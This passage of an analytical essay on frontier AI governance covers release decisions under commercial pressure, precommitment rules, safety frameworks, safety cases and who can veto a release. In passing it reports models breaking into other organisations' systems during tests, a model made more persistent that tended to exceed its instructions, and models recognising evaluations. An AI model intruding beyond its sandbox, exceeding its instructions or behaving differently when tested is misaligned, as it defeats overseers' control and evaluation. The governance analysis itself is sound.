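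Patel's argument also implies that a company that withholds a strong model but uses it heavily for research may be more dangerous than one that releases it. A developer's claim to have held a model back means little unless the company also explains who is still using the model and for what. Anthropic's decision to limit its own staff's use of a frontier model may therefore have been one of its more important decisions, although it attracted less attention than the postponed training.

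### How pressure produces ignorance

Ignorance and failed containment appear to explain more of the harm in the public cases of 2026 than developers' unwillingness to use their control does. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got into other organisations' systems during tests. Public accounts describe misconfigured environments and overlooked signs, and none establishes that managers expected an intrusion and carried on anyway. When developers recognised a serious fault in a finished model, as with Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, they held the model back. The public record for 2026 therefore does not support the claim that developers lose control mainly because they are unwilling to use it.

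However, that comparison treats ignorance as unrelated to pressure. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until July. Thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to a shared message board, and found this out only after the attack. The company had at least some of the evidence it needed, but lacked people with enough time, responsibility or suspicion to work out what it meant.

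OpenAI's later performance suggests that it could have avoided much of this ignorance. After the incident, the company installed a new monitoring system, which by its own account flagged the September breach within 15 minutes. It also used a great deal of computing power to have AI agents search its training environments for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every service they examined. OpenAI found these weaknesses within months of deciding to look, so it could probably have found many of them earlier.

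More effort would not have found every problem. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, still found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system after all this work, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. A more capable model may also find weaknesses that no human team or earlier model noticed. Giving evaluators another three months would not necessarily solve evaluation awareness either, because researchers don't yet know how to build a test that a capable model can never recognise.

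Evaluators can learn as little from a rushed test as from one the model recognises. In the earlier example, a test that caught only 20 percent of flaws left a 17 percent chance of danger after a clean result. That chance is the same whether the test was weak because the model recognised it or because managers allowed a week for work that needed two months, as critics alleged of OpenAI's testing in 2024 and 2025. In both cases, the company can truthfully report that its evaluations found no sign of the flaw.

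If the model later causes harm, the company can truthfully say that it did not know. An investigator who sees only the final test results will record a technical failure. To see that the schedule contributed, she would need to know which tests the evaluators asked to run, how much time they wanted and who refused.

Commercial pressure can also affect which faults a model has in the first place. Customers want agents that finish long jobs without supervision, and OpenAI's attempt to make GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent came with a greater tendency to exceed its instructions. Nobody yet knows how to reliably increase persistence without also increasing that tendency. Until someone does, how far to push persistence is a commercial choice, and the company makes it long before anyone asks whether the finished model is safe to release.

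## Rules fixed before the money is spent

A company that makes many of the choices behind a release long before the final meeting can also decide just as early which results would stop the release. A precommitment is a rule like this, set before the pressure to release begins, that limits what the company may do later.

The invented firm with the $1,000 million training run shows why such a rule is hard to keep. Before training, it would accept an expected liability of up to $100 million, and afterwards up to $1,100 million. Suppose it promises before training to withhold any model with an expected liability above $100 million, and the finished model's is $600 million. Releasing the model would still earn the firm $500 million, so it will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more than that, for example in fines or lost customers. If withholding the model also feels like a $200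 million loss to the managers, breaking the promise would have to cost more than $700 million.

A large penalty is needed to stop a firm that would profit from breaking the rule, but a much smaller one is enough when the only problem is bias. If the liability is 1,200, releasing the model loses 100, but the biased managers would release it anyway. A penalty of just over 100 would stop them, and the shareholders would be better off.

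### A specimen rule

Before training begins, the company has to settle the test, the result that counts as failing, the consequence and the exceptions. For a model that might help attackers break into computer networks, the rule could read:

> An outside team will choose and seal 200 hacking tasks before training starts, then give them to the model. If the model completes 10 or more, only the evaluation team may use it for at least 90 days and until it completes fewer than 10 tasks from a new set of equal difficulty. The rule covers every version built on the same base model. The board may suspend the rule for up to 14 days, only to help stop a cyberattack already under way, and must publish its reasons first.

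Sealing the tasks prevents anyone from training the model on them. The 90 days give the company time to repair the model, and customers know in advance how long a failure would delay the launch.

### Where the rule would bend

An objection that could have been raised before training is a poor reason to move the threshold afterwards. Suppose the threshold is 10 tasks and the model completes 12. Someone on the launch team will point out, correctly, that nobody showed 10 to be dangerous and 9 to be safe, but she could have said so before training. A new discovery can be a good reason to move it, for instance that the model had memorised published solutions to three of the tasks.

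Under the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that could replicate and adapt on its own would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards. According to the changelog in the 2026 version, in October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that required only further evaluation and faster preparation. The company had come to think that the abilities it originally had in mind did not call for the stricter safeguards.

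A company can also keep the threshold but weaken the test by giving the model fewer tools or less time, or it can repeat the test until the model passes. A borderline model that fails 70 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The specimen rule discourages repeated testing because the third attempt comes half a year after the first.

Anthropic has had trouble with its own testing rules. In 2024, it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline and found that some of them had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Anthropic was able to relax a deadline it had just missed, though the delay was minor and rushed tests are a real problem, as OpenAI's week with GPT-4o suggests. In the same revision, it stopped specifying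 its tests in advance, because the best ones changed too often for its board to approve each of them. Its staff now had to argue that a model was well short of the threshold, which is more flexible but gives outsiders less to check.

A firm can also avoid its own rules by changing how it classifies things. It might describe paying customers as members of the "evaluation team", call a new model a minor update, or decide that the rules no longer cover a whole type of danger. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had been rated above low. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with it through rules for the model's behaviour and limits on political use. It wanted the framework to cover only dangers that are, among other things, measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy. That limit is defensible,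 but it meant that a high score for persuasion could no longer block a launch under the framework.

Developers have the most room to classify a model in the way that suits them when results are uncertain. In August 2026, OpenAI did not yet know whether its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it treated that uncertainty as a reason for caution. It tightened security because it "cannot rule out" that level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused work on Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements. In February of that year, Anthropic had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that the judgement was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk,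 which met part of the requirement that crossing the threshold would have triggered.

The exception is easiest to stretch when the firm itself judges whether it applies. A board that may suspend the rule "in an emergency" will be tempted to treat a rival's launch as one, so the specimen specifies a single kind of emergency and a time limit.

A company can't keep the same rules forever, because it learns more about the dangers with each model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update their policies as their understanding deepens. One option is to apply stricter rules immediately but looser rules only to training runs that start afterwards. The company could then correct a bad rule without relaxing it for a model it was waiting to sell.

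### Executives and failing products

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested precommitment on senior executives in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. In controlled experiments, executives had to decide whether to stop a new product whose launch had gone badly. They showed a strong bias towards continuing, so the researchers devised five decision aids and tested whether any reduced this bias.

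Neither giving the executives better information nor asking them at launch to write their own rule for when to stop greatly reduced the bias. The procedures that worked best were having the executives commit at launch to a predetermined rule they had not written, and having a new person decide whether to stop. The new decision-maker did slightly better than the predetermined rule, but no procedure reduced commitment to the failing product to the level of the control condition.

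This is awkward for AI developers, whose safety frameworks are largely rules they have written for themselves. How much it matters depends on a person's role in the company. A framework that the board approved years ago is a predetermined rule to a product manager, but closer to a self-specified one to the chief executive. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework propose changes, and the board approves them.

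The result on information is also a reason to doubt that better evaluations will be enough. But the executives' products were visibly failing, while developers in the AI incidents of 2026 often did not know what was wrong, so better information would have helped them more than it helped the executives.

The experiments concerned commercial failure after a launch, so they don't show how managers would treat a dangerous model that sells well. They also don't establish why even a newcomer keeps some of the bias. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) compared three possible causes of escalation. Two depend on a manager's involvement in the original decision, and the third on her earlier beliefs about the product. If beliefs are part of the cause, a newcomer who prepares by reading the old team's forecasts may pick up their optimism, so she would do better to read the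 test results first.

### The pause pledge

The best-known precommitment in AI was Anthropic's 2023 policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

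Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor, a news outlet, quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member said the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did to hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

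Odysseus had himself tied up because he knew he would want to get loose. Pressure from competitors was just as foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge that lapses under it offers little protection against the pressure a developer is most likely to face. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge in anticipation of that pressure. Still, announcing the change openly was better than keeping a written promise it no longer expected to honour.

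In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI developers worthless. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

Version 3.0 still includes some conditional promises about "highly capable" models, which could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

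| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until it matches their safety |
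| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The promises to delay in the first two rows don't cover the case where competition is fiercest. If one careless rival is close behind, Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have contained the risk, so neither promise applies. The top position in Epoch AI's ranking changes hands so often that a secure lead may be rare.

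Anthropic published three more revisions by the end of May. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and kept the appendix on competitors. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviews, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The freedom to pause is not a commitment, since any company can pause. But Anthropic did hold back Mythos for months in 2026, after dropping the pledge. A company can therefore show restraint without a binding rule, though outsiders then have less reason to rely on that restraint.

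### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements. The 2025 update says that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

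The clause sensibly applies only after a rival has released something, and the public acknowledgement would allow outsiders to object. Its weak point is the assessment of overall risk. If five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, each can say that its own share is modest compared with what the others are already doing, even though together they have added about five points. Anthropic's policy allows a similar argument but makes it harder to use, by requiring the board and the trust to approve the risk report explicitly if comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

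*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" even without the clause, because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be and gives little detail about the evaluations. A threshold is easy to meet when the test for it isn't specified. The *Preparedness Framework* also lets OpenAI's leaders reject the advice of the company's safety group.

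In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A precommitment is supposed to hold at that point. OpenAI described the accompanying changes as stricter, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. Tightening a rule under pressure does not undermine its purpose, but a company that can tighten its rules this freely can also loosen them.

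### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make this argument before proceeding. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power.

On 28 September 2026, the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It covers technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that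 is hard to predict.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to customers. Its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that such requirements slow the company's releases.

Requiring the people who want to proceed to make the case mainly counters organisational momentum. Thiokol's engineers would have had a much stronger position if NASA had required proof that the cold was safe before launching Challenger. An early review can also address risks that arise before release, which a release rule cannot. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* notes that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with what the models can do.

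A review between pretraining and post-training changes financial incentives less than its timing suggests. Suppose the hypothetical firm has spent 800 on pretraining and has 200 left to spend on post-training. It will continue if its expected liability is below 900. That threshold was 100 before pretraining and will be 1,100 at release. To change the incentives much, the review would have to come before pretraining, when the reviewers have no model to test.

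In August, OpenAI delayed the start of its largest planned reinforcement learning run, an expensive step, while it trained and tested smaller models to gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Smaller models can supply some of the evidence missing at the start, provided the larger model does not behave in ways the smaller ones never did. OpenAI gave no date for starting the run, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president, said staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Without a deadline, a team has less reason to hurry its tests, though managers may grow impatient.

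A safety case can fail because the people writing it want the project to continue and choose evidence that supports continuing it. The document can also become a formality, like NASA's readiness paperwork for Challenger. One remedy is to require the writers to state what evidence would prove the case wrong before anyone collects that evidence.

### Leaving time and money for a failed test

Many launch plans assume that the model will pass. *Past the Tipping Point* (2001), a study of product development, describes a project that had serious flaws a few months before its launch date. No one had left room for a delay, and postponing the launch would have jeopardised other products, whose designs already allowed for the new product's shape, and upset plans for the future product line. So developers worked almost without a break for months, carried parts to the testing stations by hand, and reported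 to senior managers every week.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of needing a three-month repair. The average delay is about 18 days, but adding 18 spare days to the plan wouldn't help, because the company will need either none of them or about 90. It would do better to prepare two dates and wait until after the test to tell partners which one applies. If it has already told them the earlier date and the model fails the test, it will also have to break a promise to customers.

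The invented firm would also have to set aside 200 to repeat post-training, or it might not be able to afford the repair after a failed test. But teams tend to use reserves of time and money for other things. A team with three spare months may fill them with new features, and if it can keep whatever it doesn't spend on repairs, it has a reason to decide that none are needed. If the model passes, the reserve should go back to the company as a whole.

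### Contracts that allow for delay

A planned delay doesn't help a firm that will go bankrupt during it. The hypothetical firm with $300 million in the bank and a $900 million computing bill was willing to release almost any model to avoid default. Its supplier could relieve this pressure by agreeing in advance to postpone a quarterly payment of $225 million if the model failed an outside test.

This could be cheap. At 10 percent interest a year, waiting three months for the money would cost the supplier about $5.6 million. If there is a 10 percent chance that the firm will use the clause, a fair price for it is about $600,000. A clause that cancelled the payment would be worth $22.5 million if the supplier could not sell the computing to anyone else, though it probably could while chips are scarce. Lenders could make similar arrangements by agreeing that a delay after a failed test does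 not count as missing a revenue target.

A firm with disappointing sales might fail a test on purpose to postpone its bills, so an outsider would have to run the test. Suppliers that have borrowed heavily to build data centres may also be unable to wait for the money, especially if several developers fail their tests at once. The clause postponing payment has to be in the contract before the firm gets into trouble. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety framework, already reviews major contracts for consistency with it and could ask for such a clause.

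Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and propose that investors, insurers and cloud providers make outside supervision a condition of funding, insurance and computing power. Some of the financial pressure on developers would then favour supervision, because a developer that refused it would lose its funding. The proposal depends on providers being willing to turn away large customers, and some providers own shares in those customers.

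### Two published clocks

Outsiders can't easily see pressure from rivals until something goes wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of models. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review it defined in advance. The review covers what the model can do, what it can no longer be trusted with and what remains unexplained.

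Suppose a developer takes four months to build each model and starts the next one immediately, while its only review team needs six months for each check.

| Model | Finished in month | Check starts | Check ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Second | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Third | 12 | 16 | 22 |

When the third model is ready, the team has finished checking only the first, and it falls two months further behind with each generation. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings that a company carries into its next model "review debt". They don't claim that checking has to be faster than building, and they warn that a review's length doesn't determine its quality. The developer should therefore also publish a rule, fixed in advance, for what the reviewers must complete before the next step.

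In the example, a rule that no training may start until the previous model's check is complete would stretch each generation from four months to ten. A company that adopted it alone would soon fall behind, so it would be tempted to shorten the check. It could also start timing the build late, or define the check so narrowly that it excludes the hardest questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to keep the raw logs and publish any change in how it counts. Until a supervisor exists, the developer would do the timing itself.

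Publishing how long checks take may even make the checking worse. If journalists treat a long check as a sign of trouble, a developer will look better by hurrying its reviewers. Listing the unanswered questions next to each published time would make a rushed check harder to hide.

### Rules that wait for enough signatures

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding limits on training and release should take effect only when a set number of developers have signed, as many treaties do, so that no developer has to stop alone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both firms should sign a contract that binds neither until both have signed. A firm that signs loses nothing if its rival refuses and gains another 350 if the rival agrees.

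The number of signatures matters a great deal. If a third firm stays out and releases a better model on the original date, each signatory ends up 17 worse off than if it had released immediately. A threshold that leaves out an important rival can therefore make restraint unprofitable, but requiring every developer to sign gives the most reluctant one a veto. Signing binds no one until the contract takes effect, so a company can collect praise for supporting a rule it expects never to apply. Antitrust law may also block the agreement.

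A developer might also sign a contract and later withdraw. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a contract is least binding when it is most needed, because a company that would have to stop years of work can withdraw or move the work elsewhere. A long notice period would help. If a model stays profitable for nine months and leaving the contract takes 12, the company can't leave in time to profit from the model.

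A law would also bind companies that refuse to sign. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September that the company wanted Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. At least among American developers, this would address the competitive pressure that both companies cite when they make their own rules conditional. But legislators can loosen a threshold just as a company can, and the developers they mean to restrain will be advising them on where to set it.

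## Who should hold the power to stop a release

Somebody has to apply any rule about when to withhold a model. In many companies that would be the chief executive, who also approved the training run, announced the model and promised investors revenue from it. Researchers who study escalation of commitment have long suggested that whoever approved the spending should not judge the result alone.

People tend to judge their own choices leniently. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites a 1982 experiment by Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman, in which 298 business students reviewed two years of poor results from a recently promoted employee. Students who had chosen the employee for promotion gave higher ratings and larger rewards, and expected better future work, than students who believed someone else had made the choice. An executive who approved a model may be similarly lenient when reading its safety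 results.

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, looked for the same tendency in 132 Californian banks over nine years. After senior managers left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. This fits Guenzel's finding that past costs influence decisions less after the chief executive who made a purchase leaves. But new managers also have a selfish reason to write off old loans quickly, because they can still blame their predecessors for the losses.

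Direct tests of separating the original decision from later ones are less encouraging. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tried it in a working organisation and found only conditional support (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*). Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 replication of Staw's experiment tested specifically whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation, and its results were mixed. Separation probably helps, but it is unlikely to remove the problem.

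Even an unbiased newcomer would often make the same decision. In the invented firm, she would decide differently from the biased managers only if the finished model's expected liability fell between $1,100 million and $1,300 million. She also would not protect outsiders if her job were to increase profits and the firm expected to pay for only a small part of the harm. A second executive can correct the bias, but taking harm to outsiders into account requires a decision-maker who answers to somebody other than the shareholders.

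### How loan officers avoided supervision

*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examines a bank's attempt to stop its loan officers from lending more and more to borrowers in trouble. When an officer gave a borrower a worse risk rating, the bank could monitor the officer more closely or give the decision to someone else. Both measures reduced this escalation. Kirby and Davis had earlier found in an experiment that closer monitoring reduced escalation.

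Some officers evaded the system by not reporting that a borrower had become riskier, which McNamara and colleagues call "intervention avoidance". Officers were more likely to keep underrating a borrower's risk if an honest rating would have brought closer monitoring or threatened to pass the decision to somebody else. The two threats had similar effects, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 in the results that *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes, and neither result is likely to be due to chance.

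The officers then increased their commitment to these borrowers by more than 30 percent on average, significantly more than for borrowers they had correctly rated as no riskier than before. Honest optimism may explain some of the increase, since an officer who wrongly thinks a borrower is sound will both rate it well and lend it more. But optimism alone does not easily explain why officers underrated risk more often when they would have lost their freedom by rating it accurately.

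*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* still concludes that the bank's system was an improvement overall, and a hypothetical example shows how it could be. A bank has 100 troubled borrowers who each owe $10 million. Unsupervised officers lend each of them another 10 percent, or $100 million in total. Supervised officers admit that 80 are in trouble and lend them nothing more, but hide the problems of the other 20 and lend them another 30 percent, or $60 million in total. Supervision reduces new lending by $40 million, but all the new money goes to borrowers that no one else is examining.

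A safety veto could lead a developer's teams to understate the severity of incidents. If classing an incident as serious brings in outside reviewers and delays the launch by a month, the team responsible has a reason to class it as moderate. Executives would then see fewer serious incidents after introducing the veto and might conclude that their models had become safer.

Whether a team hides a problem depends on what it expects to lose by doing so. If a review costs the team R, and hiding the problem carries a probability p of discovery and a penalty F, a team that cares only about its own costs will hide the problem whenever

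R > pF.

If outsiders discover only one hidden problem in five, the penalty has to be more than five times as burdensome as the review. A harsher penalty might frighten people who have made honest mistakes. The company can also raise p by rechecking a random sample of incidents, or lower R by giving the team extra staff during a review.

An organization can also review every new model, whatever its developers report, so that they can't avoid a review by hiding a problem. Banks can similarly move loan officers to new borrowers every few years, regardless of how the loans are performing. An officer who knows that a successor will soon read the file has a reason to report bad news first. Reviewing every model takes more time, because reviewers also have to examine models with nothing wrong.

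### Judging how people decided

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of getting people to respond to evidence that a project is failing. Three worked best: making failure less threatening, setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the project missed them, and judging people by how they made a decision rather than by its outcome. Judging people by outcomes tended to make them more committed to the project, perhaps because stopping makes a bad outcome certain.

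FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate the result on judging people, made by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. They kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as they could but did not find the original effects, so they ran a second experiment in which they held people accountable more forcefully. Dunegan and colleagues also found no support for a related remedy, reducing the risk that a project would fail.

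There is still a good reason to judge release decisions by how people made them, because results are weak evidence about rare dangers. If a model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, releasing it will turn out well 98 times in 100, and a company that rewards results will usually reward the person who took the risk. Someone who stops the release can almost never show that the disaster would have happened.

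Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. If something later goes seriously wrong, reviewers would ask whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic. The decision-maker could defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not ignoring a warning without giving a written reason.

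Blame can also make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. A release officer who is blamed for every accident but never for a delay would similarly hold back nearly every model.

People who call for a stop may also be trusted less for it. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants, which found that people trust decision-makers who persist with a failing course more than those who give it up. Those who persisted also proved more trustworthy, so this trust is not simply a mistake. But a manager who cancels a launch for good reasons may look unreliable to colleagues who worked on it for a year.

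Rosenbacke and colleagues would protect people who object to a launch the way Toyota protects workers who pull the "andon cord", which stops the production line. Any worker may pull it, and nobody may punish them for it. The proposal would also keep objectors' names out of the public record and require that their pay and promotion not depend on the launch.

### Four places to put the decision

A company or a government could give the power to stop a release to an internal safety team, a board committee, outside evaluators who work inside the company, or a public supervisor. Each arrangement is weak on at least one of the four conditions for institutional control: information, independence, authority and time.

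| Who can stop the release | Information | Independence | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team with a veto | Sees problems as they arise | Weak, since the company decides its pay and careers | Strong until executives overrule it or change its role | Can act within hours |
| Board committee | Mostly what managers pass on | Better, if members have no stake in the launch | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets occasionally |
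| Embedded outside evaluators | Nearly as good as a safety team's, if the access has few exceptions | Depends on who pays and who can dismiss them | None, unless a contract gives it to them | Can follow a model through training |
| Public supervisor | Whatever the law entitles it to, if it can hire people who understand it | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Can order a stop where the law allows | Slow if it must hold hearings |

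An internal team is the cheapest and quickest option, and it would probably be enough to counter bias and organizational momentum. It is least useful when the company knows about a danger but would still profit from releasing the model, because the executives who want the profit also employ the team. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can reject the advice of the company's safety group.

A board committee has the authority that a safety team lacks, but it can only act on problems it hears about. The top managers for the Challenger launch never heard the engineers' warning. A committee would do better if safety staff could write to it without going through the executives.

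Rosenbacke and colleagues want one person, rather than a committee, to own each decision, because responsibility can disappear into a group. But in an experiment by Whyte quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, people who had shared in a group decision to start a failing project escalated less often and less severely than people who were personally responsible for it. If groups are less inclined to defend their past decisions, naming one person could make escalation worse.

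The two findings are compatible if a different named person answers for each decision. One executive could answer for the training budget and another for the release. Once the second executive approves a release, she has her own decision to defend, so a third person should decide whether to withdraw the model if complaints come in. A small developer may not have three suitable people. Groups may also be reluctant to reopen a question if their members worked hard to agree on it.

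### Evaluators with access but no veto

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as an employee, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could watch training as it happened and talk to the engineers, which would help with problems that companies discover too late. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities at OpenAI that the company's own long search had missed.

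Under both pledges, as made in September, evaluators could ask questions, warn the company and perhaps publish, but they couldn't stop anything. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had said who outside the company could. Anthropic had cited bank supervision as its model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the plan left out three things bank supervisors have: funding that doesn't depend on the bank's discretion, a series of increasingly severe measures, and the power to act at the end of that series.

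A pooled fund would pay the evaluators. Every participating developer would contribute to it, and an independent body would run it. If five developers paid equal shares and one withdrew in protest, the evaluators would lose a fifth of their budget instead of all of it. If developers paid according to their size, the fund would depend more heavily on the largest one, which would also have the most to gain by threatening to leave. That threat would be weaker if each developer had paid its contributions years ahead.

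A concern would go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The limits matter because a manager could no longer bury a warning by doing nothing with it. At the end of this path, somebody who did not report to the chief executive could stop three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing
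- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment

This list rightly covers more than releases, since several of the accidents in 2026 involved models that no customer had used. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a contract between the developer and the independent body could create these powers without a new law. In the meantime, they ask each developer to publish a map of who can stop what and who can overrule them. The map should state whether anyone has ever used or tested each power, since an untested one may not work.

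They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, since frequent stops may mean that the supervisor is alert or that the company keeps producing bad models. They would rather know how many decisions changed after somebody objected, because a good objection may lead to a repair before anyone has to use the veto. A company could inflate this number too, by proposing reckless plans and then agreeing to moderate them.

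The European Union's AI Act gives an outside body more power. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, ask its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission will often act on a model that customers already use. It also has no power over releases outside the European market.

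Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes something between a private contract and a public regulator. He doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough, so he would have the government license several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect certified developers from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing a model.

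A certifier could not forbid a release, but it could make one more expensive by withdrawing the developer's certificate and, with it, the developer's legal protection. The invented firm, with its limit of $1,100 million, would still release if losing the certificate raised its expected liability from $600 million to $900 million, but not if it raised it to $1,200 million. If courts rarely make developers pay for misuse anyway, the protection is worth little, and threatening to withdraw it would have little effect.

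Competition between certifiers could improve their methods, but it might also lead developers to choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. He also wants certification to cover the whole company, not just individual models. That would include models that a developer uses internally but never sells, which a rule about releases would miss.

### Supervisors in banks and aircraft factories

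Banks and aircraft makers know their own products better than any outsider does, so their history is a fair test of what independence achieves. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the teams that check NASA's most critical software are technically, managerially and financially independent of the people who wrote it, because one kind of independence alone is not enough.

Boeing's 737 MAX had very little of this protection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees knew the aircraft well, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

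The FAA had practical reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft, and the regulator could not easily have hired enough people to do the checks itself. Flying had also become much safer over decades of delegated checking, so the practice does not always fail. The 737 MAX shows how it can fail when a manufacturer is rushing to match a competitor, as Boeing was with Airbus.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA had the authority to ground the aircraft, but it warned pilots and let the plane keep flying. It grounded the plane only after the second crash, when many other countries already had. An evaluator with a contractual right to stop a release might hesitate in the same way, particularly if using that right would cost a large company billions.

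Swiss bank supervision had a similar difficulty. FINMA, the country's financial supervisor, did not depend on Credit Suisse for its authority and had worried about the bank for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA later said its powers needed strengthening.

Closing a large bank can cause the panic that a supervisor is trying to prevent, so the threat to close one is hard to believe. A supervisor is more likely to use a power that does limited damage. Holding back one AI model for a month is much less drastic, especially if customers can keep using the previous model. A threat to delay a release would be less believable against a developer with only one model, because a long delay might bankrupt it.

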